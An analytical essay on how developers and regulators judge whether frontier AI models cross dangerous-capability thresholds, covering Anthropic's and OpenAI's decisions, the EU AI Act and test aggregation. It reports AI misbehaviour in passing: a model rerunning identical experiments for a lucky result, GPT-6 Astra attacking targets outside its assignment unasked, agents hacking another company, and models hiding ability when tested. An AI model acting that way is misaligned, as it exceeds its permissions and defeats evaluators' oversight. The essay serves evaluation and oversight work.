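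Anthropic gave the most weight to everyday use. Staff had worked with Mythos Preview extensively, and the officer responsible for Anthropic's policy judged that it didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic published some examples of the model's failures. In one, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, and some remained despite the user's requests to check the facts. In another, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, many of them repeats of identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

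It is reasonable to give everyday use this much weight, because formal tests need clear goals and quick ways to check an answer, and models are unusually good at such tasks. Real research includes vague projects that last for weeks. But Anthropic chose the published examples to illustrate a conclusion it had already reached, and they don't show how often such failures occur. Anthropic also says that the basis for its judgement is "inherently difficult" to make legible, and that it was less confident in this conclusion than in those about earlier models.

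A test by an outside partner was broadly consistent with that judgement. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. The model tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. It had limited time, but the project was unusually easy to verify, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on vaguer research.

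Anthropic could use a simpler argument for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic (2026) reported that Sonnet 5 scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation, so if Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the threshold, Sonnet 5 hadn't either. However, with this kind of comparison, any mistake about the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

### Leading a quarter of the work without doubling the pace

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without any human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains AL3 and AL4. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August,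 up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

A month earlier, Anthropic had been more cautious in its risk report, judging that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic likewise judged that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers and hadn't crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

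These claims are compatible because the share of work that AI leads is different from the time it saves. If the AI-led 26% took no time at all and nothing else changed, the whole would take 74% as long, so the pace would rise only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times. More generally, for work done one piece after another,

overall speedup = 1 / Σ(sᵢ/kᵢ),

where sᵢ is the share of the original working time spent on one kind of work and kᵢ is how much faster AI makes it. In the two invented cases below, AI leads 26% of the work, collaborates on 64% and has little effect on the remaining 10%.

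| Speedup of AI-led work | Speedup of collaborative work | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 5 times | 2 times | 2.1 times |

The overall speedup is below 2 in one case and above 2 in the other, although AI leads the same share of work in both. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have to know how much time AI saves on collaborative work, which the levels don't record. Even a speedup of 2.1 in people's work might not double progress if researchers then had to wait for computing power.

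The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how much each piece of work contributed to progress. Claude could lead a lot of routine work that matters little, or lead hardly any work and still supply one idea that speeds up everything else. So the index can't establish whether the pace of progress has doubled. It is more useful for measuring how quickly people are handing work over to AI.

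The claims also cover slightly different periods. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August report covers events only up to 15 July, while the 26% figure is for August. He adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the report but hadn't. Outsiders can't recalculate the index because Anthropic built it from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic also acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

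### Saturated cyber tests and simulated networks

Developers' cyberattack tests had also become saturated by early 2026. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved about 100% of Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, but Opus 4.6's score didn't measure how reliably it solved them. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if Opus 4.6 succeeded in any of 30 attempts, so a model with only a 15% chance of success on each attempt would pass more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.85³⁰ = 0.992). Mythos Preview, however, succeeded on every attempt at all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran.

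On CyberGym, where models try to reproduce known flaws in open-source software, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83%. Anthropic also tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It ran 250 trials, but almost every successful one relied on the same two flaws, so the trials provided much less evidence than 250 independent trials would have. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better than before, while Mythos Preview still did best.

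A cyber range is a simulated network with a goal that an attacker has to reach. It comes closer to a real attack. One of Anthropic's outside partners had a range that it estimated would take an expert more than ten hours, and Mythos Preview was the first leading model to complete it. The partner concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security and no active defences.

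The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses both cyber ranges and time horizons. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it reported faster progress on its cyber tasks than the earlier trend. A time horizon combines results from many separate tasks, so it can register gradual progress, but it needs enough long tasks and can suffer from the same scoring problem as METR's. In a range, the model has to connect its actions across a whole network, so success is hard to dismiss as skill at isolated puzzles. But a range represents only one network. Completing it is good evidence that a model can attack similar networks, while failing is weaker evidence that the model lacks this dangerous capability, because it might only have got stuck at one point that a different network wouldn't have.

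Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the general public and gave it to selected partners for defensive work. It made this decision because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. This was Anthropic's strongest restriction on the model, although the company's policy set no formal threshold for cyber risk and, according to the company, didn't require the restriction.

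### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold. On 7 August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September, it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. It restricted the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

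For the August statement, OpenAI needed only to have failed to rule out the capability in its tests, while the September declaration required positive evidence that Astra had it. OpenAI had already strengthened its controls in August, so uncertainty was enough to trigger that step. The later declaration mattered more for deciding who could use the model.

Some relevant evidence came from outside the usual tests. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. This happened in July, before either statement about Astra. A real break-in is stronger evidence of ability than a simulated one, but nobody designed this one as a measurement. It shows that OpenAI's agents could attack one target, but doesn't by itself show where Astra stood relative to the threshold.

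Most outsiders could not check the September declaration by testing Astra, because the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off and published results on 28 September. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), reports that the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result shows that Astra can complete such attacks in simulation, but the percentage reflects the model's tendency to attack unasked as well as its ability. Another model could have a lower rate simply because it was better at staying within its instructions.

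### What settled each decision

| Decision | Evidence that mattered most | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol: not a threat through automated AI research | other benchmark scores and the long-term trend | the trend, but not all of the scores OpenAI supplied |
| Opus 4.6: below the AI research threshold | survey of 16 staff | reviewers saw the questions and summaries of the follow-up |
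| Mythos Preview: below the AI research threshold | everyday use inside Anthropic | published examples, with more detail for selected reviewers |
| Mythos Preview: no general release | new flaws in widely used software | software makers could confirm flaws reported to them |
| GPT-6 Astra: stronger controls in August | failure to rule out the Critical level | little until the Institute published its tests |

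A pass mark on one named test did not settle the decision in any of these cases. The judgements that a model fell below a threshold were also harder to check than the evidence that a model was dangerous. If a model finds a serious flaw in a browser, the browser's makers can examine the flaw without trusting the company that built the model. But when a developer says that its model can't replace its researchers, it is summarising thousands of interactions that outsiders haven't seen.

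Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators could make such claims easier to check. According to Ghaffary, it intends to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its employees. They could watch how researchers use the models and survey staff, who wouldn't have to give their answers to their employer. They would also need the right to publish what they find. When METR reviewed the case for Opus 4.6, Anthropic redacted nothing, but it could have vetoed the whole review.

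## Official measures in law and company policy

In all these cases, the developer decided whether its own model had crossed a threshold, usually under rules it had written. Governments now have rules too. A rule can set a numerical threshold, describe an outcome without specifying a test, or require someone to judge the evidence as a whole. The European Union's AI Act uses all three approaches for a single concept.

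### The AI Act's presumption about training compute

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models carry "systemic risk". These companies must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. A model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition compares models with each other and doesn't refer to any particular harm, so a model could match the leaders in mathematics and programming and still be of little use to someone trying to make a virus.

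Article 51 calls for evaluating these capabilities with suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks", but names no benchmark. It does name a number. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, which are basic steps of computer arithmetic. Developers often estimate the main part of this total with

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

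where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. An invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. But the Act also counts the computation that goes into producing synthetic data and fine-tuning the model before release. If these add another 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

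The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 52*, the provider can send arguments against the classification with its notification. It has to show that, exceptionally, this model doesn't present systemic risks despite its training compute, and poor benchmark results would be obvious evidence to offer. If the Commission isn't convinced, the classification stands.

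The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reports that the newly convened panel has 60 independent experts. The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, its autonomy and tools, and how many businesses and people use it. The criteria have no fixed weights, and the Act calls for an overall assessment. A provider can later ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

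| Training compute | Legal starting point | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes high-impact capabilities | The Commission accepts the provider's arguments |
| 10²⁵ operations or fewer | No presumption | An evaluation shows high-impact capabilities, or the Commission designates the model |

The Act treats compute as an indicator of capability, calling it "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do. Compute does not define the capability, because the legal starting point in either row can be changed. It determines who has to argue the case. A total below 10²⁵ leaves the matter open, as a failed rule-in test does.

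Compute has a practical advantage over every test discussed so far, because developers know it before they train a model. Recital 112 of the EU AI Act notes that they must plan and allocate computing resources in advance. A virology test, by contrast, requires a trained model. Compute also doesn't depend on elicitation or on whether a model cheats. But as training methods improve, later models need less compute to reach the same capabilities, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through. Like a composite index, it could also miss a small specialist model, unless the Commission noticed and designated it.

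To address the first of these problems, the Act lets the Commission change the number, or add benchmarks and indicators to it, through a delegated act. This is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. There is no public sign that the Commission has used this power. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

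The index proposed for the Joint Research Centre is one of six non-binding studies that the European Commission expects to inform its work under the Act. Another, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025), proposes two triggers, one for general capability and one based on safety benchmarks for specific risks such as cyber offence. Models that reach a capability threshold, or that companies intend for high-risk uses, would take the more expensive safety tests. The classification would then account for particular hazards, which the present numerical threshold doesn't. But the study describes safety benchmarks as still in development, and the weak correlations among existing ones suggest that the choice of benchmark would matter a great deal.

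### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 also uses a compute threshold. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the European presumption but outside both state laws.

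A revenue threshold limits the burden to companies that can afford it, but it leaves out a small company with a dangerous model, because revenue doesn't measure danger.

Neither state law specifies a test for deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) describes these laws as requiring developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. California defines catastrophic risk by its outcome, for example a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. But each company chooses its own tests and pass marks for that risk. Regulators can check that a company has a framework and follows it, but two companies with the same test results could lawfully reach opposite conclusions about whether their models have a dangerous capability.

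A company can also work with more than one definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and the company handles California's statutory definition in a separate compliance document.

### Company thresholds that describe an outcome

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. For cyberattacks, Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework describes these dangerous capabilities but doesn't specify a benchmark and score for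 establishing that a model has them.

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons still uses the "significantly help" wording that applied to Claude Opus 4. The threshold for new weapons is more specific and depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to footnotes, "small" means hundreds, the team might have millions of dollars, and the comparison is with a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

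These fixed baselines prevent the drift that can occur when a developer compares its model only with other recent ones, as Reflection did with Beam. But they make uplift studies harder to run, because the comparison group could not use search engines that now include newer AI.

Google DeepMind's framework describes "critical capability levels" in words, much as OpenAI's does, but the company also sets alert thresholds on particular tests, low enough that a model should reach them before it reaches the critical level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one cyber level, but after further assessment Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the level itself.

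An alert threshold uses a low score to rule out a dangerous capability, with a safety margin, and the company relies on that result only until the next round of tests. This is a sensible use of a benchmark because a high score doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. The margin needed depends on how fast models improve between tests and how much the score could rise with better elicitation.

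### From fixed tests to risk reports at Anthropic

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, relied on tests specified in advance and a sixfold buffer in compute between the models it tested and the danger level. The company dropped both in October 2024. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold required, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. The science of evaluation also couldn't support a precise buffer. From then on, Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, using whatever evidence it considered best.

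The requirements for models that crossed a capability threshold remained strict. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk at an acceptable level.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, keeps the thresholds but weakens their link to consequences. It separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to following the recommendations by itself. It also replaces lists of required controls for future models with a general standard that a developer should make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers capabilities, threat models and safeguards together and concludes with an overall assessment.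 Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. It had found capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and it gave biology as the example. Its models' biology results fell in the region that the reduction pair leaves undetermined, and laboratory trials took too long to resolve them. Anthropic concluded that a policy built on yes-or-no answers worked badly in such cases.

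Anthropic's other reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delaying a model as needed if it has a significant lead in developing highly capable models, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. It can still pause in other cases, but the policy doesn't require it to.

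*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports an exchange in which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode lists this change among his criticisms of the company. He objects that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when a developer can't give enough assurance about risk. The criticism is strongest where evidence is ambiguous. In 2025, uncertainty about biology led Anthropic to apply stricter protections, and the old policy gave it a reason to do so. Under the new policy, people who also have to think about competitors weigh the same uncertainty as one consideration in an overall assessment. Ambiguous tests are a real problem, and keeping the old commitment wouldn't have made them clearer. But Anthropic could have changed how it judges capability without changing what it promised to do about it.

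### Defining a doubling of AI progress

The policy's threshold for automated AI research shows that even a numerical threshold is hard to put into words. A model can meet it by replacing the company's researchers at a "competitive" cost, which means up to five times what the researchers cost. A doubled rate of progress also meets the threshold, but only if AI plausibly helped cause it.

The February wording defined the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the growth of capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant capabilities. Staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, which would have been well past a threshold based on doubled productivity.

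The policy's example of a doubling starts from a normal year in which developers use three times as much compute and make their methods three times as efficient, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 times the "effective" compute. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. If compute still grew only threefold, the rest of the gain would have to come from methods, which researchers, or AI systems doing research, can speed up most directly. Methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

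Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. It considered a case in which progress would have slowed without AI, but AI kept it at its old rate. Progress might then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but it wouldn't be speeding up. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a feedback loop. The choice is reasonable, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the concept "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the company whose models are being assessed can therefore change what counts while the evidence is coming in. Anthropic publishes each change with its reasons, so outsiders can at least compare the versions.

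### What outsiders can verify

| Kind of rule | Examples | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| A named number | The AI Act's compute presumption; the compute and revenue figures in California and New York | The total, with access to training or financial records |
| A described outcome with the test left open | OpenAI's High and Critical levels; Google DeepMind's critical capability levels; Anthropic's weapons thresholds | Whether the chosen tests support the verdict, if the developer publishes enough about them |
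| An overall judgement | Designation under Annex XIII; Anthropic's Risk Reports | Whether the reasoning is sound, with access to the evidence behind it |

Anthropic's policy includes external review to make up for the loss of fixed tests. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic may redact their copy of the report only for legal reasons. However, the policy requires a review only when the public report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be past the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic wrongly judged that no model had passed the threshold, the policy would therefore not require anyone outside the company to check that judgement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases, and Anthropic can arrange one voluntarily.

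In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August 2026 report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold of 2 had not been crossed. METR's newer estimate, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was about 2, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3. If a law had made this factor the official measure, a difference of 0.03 could have decided the outcome, although the uncertainty was many times larger.

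On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. This wording is useful because, under a rule tied to a benchmark trend, the company would have had to wait for later models' scores.

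But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious if the danger is rapid progress, but it applies most strongly to the evidence outsiders would most need to judge whether Anthropic is right.

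## Choosing between one official test, a combined score and several tests

None of these laws and policies names a single test that settles whether a model has a dangerous capability. There are good reasons to want one, but each faces a serious objection.

### The case for one official test

If every developer runs the same test with the same settings, a regulator can compare models from different companies and years. Salaudeen and colleagues say shared benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, gave universities and companies a common measure of progress. They add that training methods that raised scores on several benchmarks also tended to work on new tasks. But once the test is saturated, the regulator needs a new one and has to rerun old models on it to keep the record continuous.

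With an official test, developers also know the rule in advance, so they can prepare safeguards before a model is finished. But they can also train for the test. Developers have a reason to inflate scores on ordinary coding benchmarks, which attract customers, but to lower scores on a test of dangerous capability, where a high score brings legal duties. A developer could remove the tested knowledge and leave related knowledge in place, or put little effort into elicitation. The reputational deterrent that Hobbhahn and colleagues partly rely on would hardly help, because a low virology score would put off few customers.

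A model might also underperform on tests without its developer's involvement. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that if a model can do this, every statement about its capability carries an error that nobody can measure. The safety case it discusses therefore relies on controls that don't depend on capability scores. Monitoring examines the code an agent writes, and physical safeguards work the same however able the agent is. These controls work well for an agent inside a company, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether a model could help someone make a virus.

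The third argument for one official test is that nobody can choose the most favourable test after seeing the results. In the biology studies, whether uplift met a fivefold threshold depended on the choice of outcome and ratio. But the people who write the rule still have to choose a test, and people can come to define the capability as only what that test covers. If WMDP became the official measure of biological capability, developers would have little reason to measure how well a model guides a beginner through laboratory work. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that classifying models under Article 51 of the AI Act with benchmarks that don't capture the risk could create a false sense of security.

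Finally, outsiders can rerun a public test. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit CAIS, describes reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 on a coding benchmark. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. Rerunning the test could not show whether the score measured coding ability. Publishing a test also lets its answers leak into training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks so that developers can assess their own models, and suggest that the regulator could keep hidden questions as a check. Outsiders couldn't verify results on the hidden questions.

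### How SWE-bench Verified became a standard and failed

SWE-bench asks a model to fix real bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects and checks the fixes with hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI was using it as one of several measures for the Medium level of "model autonomy" in its Preparedness Framework, and suspected that flawed problems made models look weaker than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how three software developers examined each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI dropped any problem that even one of them considered seriously flawed. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original set. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible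 ones.

OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen some of the public code in training, and that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of the risk level. It also showed how much elicitation affected scores. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early set-up and 28.3% with a better one. Developers still made the new benchmark a standard part of their model announcements, and Hobbhahn and colleagues included 50 of its problems in their proposed basket.

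In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. Others checked for extra features. In one case, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one.

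The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI had picked, which a model often failed. It comes to 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, so the flaws could account for most of the 19 points between the best model's score and 100%.

Memorization, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI probed could reproduce original fixes or problem descriptions for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

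OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement after about five months, when it published its audit in July 2026. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's AI-assisted review judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken. The top score of 80.3% means the best model passed 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the first count and 482 by the second. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass.

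Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a saturation rule that requires scores within one point of the ceiling. This rule would not have caught the problems with SWE-bench Verified. Even if a regulator lowered the ceiling to 83.6% to allow for faulty questions, as they would permit, the best score of 80.9% would still be nearly three points below it. Only an audit could find these faults. OpenAI could act on its audits by publishing a web page, but a regulator whose law named the benchmark might have had to wait for an amendment.

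OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because it was judging a benchmark on which its own models competed. That conflict would be stronger with an official test of dangerous capability, because the companies best able to audit the test would also gain if the regulator dropped it.

### Three tests and four decision rules

A regulator that keeps several tests has to decide how many must indicate danger before safeguards apply. Suppose three tests each detect 80% of dangerous models and clear 90% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe the same choice in medicine, where doctors call the any-one rule "believe the positive". It misses a dangerous model only if all three tests do, so it detects

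1 − (1 − 0.8)³ = 99.2%.

It clears a safe model only if all three tests do, which happens 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. The last two columns below assume that 200 of every 1,000 models are dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous models detected | Safe models cleared | Misses per 1,000 models | False alarms per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official test | 80% | 90% | 40 | 80 |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 72.9% | 2 | 217 |
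| Two of three | 89.6% | 97.2% | 21 | 22 |
| All three | 51.2% | 99.9% | 98 | 1 |

If a model is classified as dangerous when at least two of three tests flag it, there are fewer missed dangerous models and fewer false alarms than with one official test. Requiring all three tests to flag it has the same effect as letting the developer pick the most favourable result afterwards, because a dangerous model goes undetected if any one test clears it. Naming one test in advance raises detection from 51.2% to 80%. Naming three tests and a rule for combining them in advance also prevents developers from picking the result they prefer, and can be more accurate than one test.

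The choice between any one and two of three depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Any one avoids about 19 more misses and causes about 194 more false alarms, so it is better once a miss costs more than about ten times as much. In general,

break-even cost ratio = [(1 − π) / π] × (extra false-alarm rate / extra detection rate),

where π is the share of models that are dangerous. Here it is 4 × 0.243/0.096 = 10.1.

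| Share of models that are dangerous | Cost of a miss, in false alarms, above which any one is better |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 5 | 10 |
| 1 in 20 | 48 |
| 1 in 100 | 251 |

Nobody knows the true share, and it depends on where the regulator puts the threshold. For a capability that could lead to a pandemic, a ratio of 48 or even 251 seems easy to justify. But false alarms still matter. If one model in five is dangerous, fewer than half of the alarms under the any-one rule would be real. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, warns that labelling too many models as risky could impose disproportionate burdens, particularly on small companies, and that labelling too few leaves serious dangers unaddressed.

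The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the alarm triggers. Tighter security burdens a developer much less than withholding a model. A policy could therefore require a positive result on any one of three tests for light precautions and on two of three for severe restrictions. OpenAI took a broadly similar approach to GPT-6 Astra, with stronger controls first and restricted access later.

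Using several tests also gives some protection against manipulation. Suppose a developer trains a dangerous model so that one test never detects it. If that is the official test, detection falls to zero. If two of three tests must detect the model, both remaining tests have to do so, which happens 64% of the time. If any one test is enough, the remaining tests detect the model 96% of the time.

### When the tests make the same mistakes

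All these figures assume independent errors. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, note that researchers often assume this because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on one another. A study of tests for a disease in sheep, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, gives the correction for two tests. Under the any-one rule,

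share detected = 1 − [(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) + v]

share cleared = c₁c₂ + w,

where d₁ and d₂ are the shares of dangerous models that the tests detect and c₁ and c₂ the shares of safe models they clear. The covariances v and w measure how far the tests' results go together among dangerous models and among safe ones. For two tests with the same 80% and 90% rates, the results are:

| Correlation between the tests' results, within each group | Detected by any one of two | Cleared by both |
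|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 80% | 90% |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding the second test raises detection by 8 points instead of 16. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when tests are correlated, the second is worse at finding cases the first missed. In this example, it finds 40% of them instead of 80%. The second test also adds fewer false alarms, but if the correlation is perfect, it adds only expense.

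A shared blind spot does more damage. Suppose one dangerous model in ten recognises that it is being tested and hides its ability on all three tests, while each test still detects 80% of dangerous models overall. The any-one rule then detects 89.9% of dangerous models instead of 99.2%, and the two-of-three rule detects 86.9%. The any-one rule loses most of its advantage, and the break-even cost ratio rises from 10 to 33. More tests with the same blind spot could not raise detection above 90%.

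Something like this may have happened to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI used an any-one rule for its human reviewers, and at least 82 flawed problems still passed review by three developers each. The reviewers may have overlooked the same things, or each may have missed many flaws. The later reviewers had the advantage of knowing which problems a strong model kept failing.

A regulator can bound the any-one rule's error rates without knowing the correlation between the tests. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* states that the rule's false-alarm rate for two tests can't exceed the sum of their separate rates. By the same reasoning, the three tests here would together flag at most 30% of safe models and detect at least 80% of dangerous ones. Detection could therefore be anywhere from no better than with a single test to nearly perfect.

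### When the tests measure different skills

Combining weakly correlated tests may not give the full gain. The calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent and that each test has an 80% chance of detecting every kind of dangerous model. The second assumption may fail if the tests correlate weakly because they measure different skills.

Suppose there are three equally common kinds of dangerous model, each with a different hazardous skill, and one test for each skill. Each test detects 80% of the models with its skill and has a 10% false-alarm rate on the others. If a flag from any one test is enough, the tests together detect 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 83.8% of dangerous models. If two flags are required, they detect only 15.4%, because each model has only one of the skills and at least one of the flags must be a false alarm.

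To compare a pass-or-fail rule with a combined score, suppose the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves with the same spread. If a test detects 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones, the centres of the two curves are 2.12 standard deviations apart. If all three tests measure one capability, averaging them widens the gap to 2.12 × √3 = 3.68. If a dangerous model stands out on only one test, averaging shrinks the gap to 2.12/√3 = 1.23. In the table, the pass mark for the average gives the same false-alarm rate as the rule above it.

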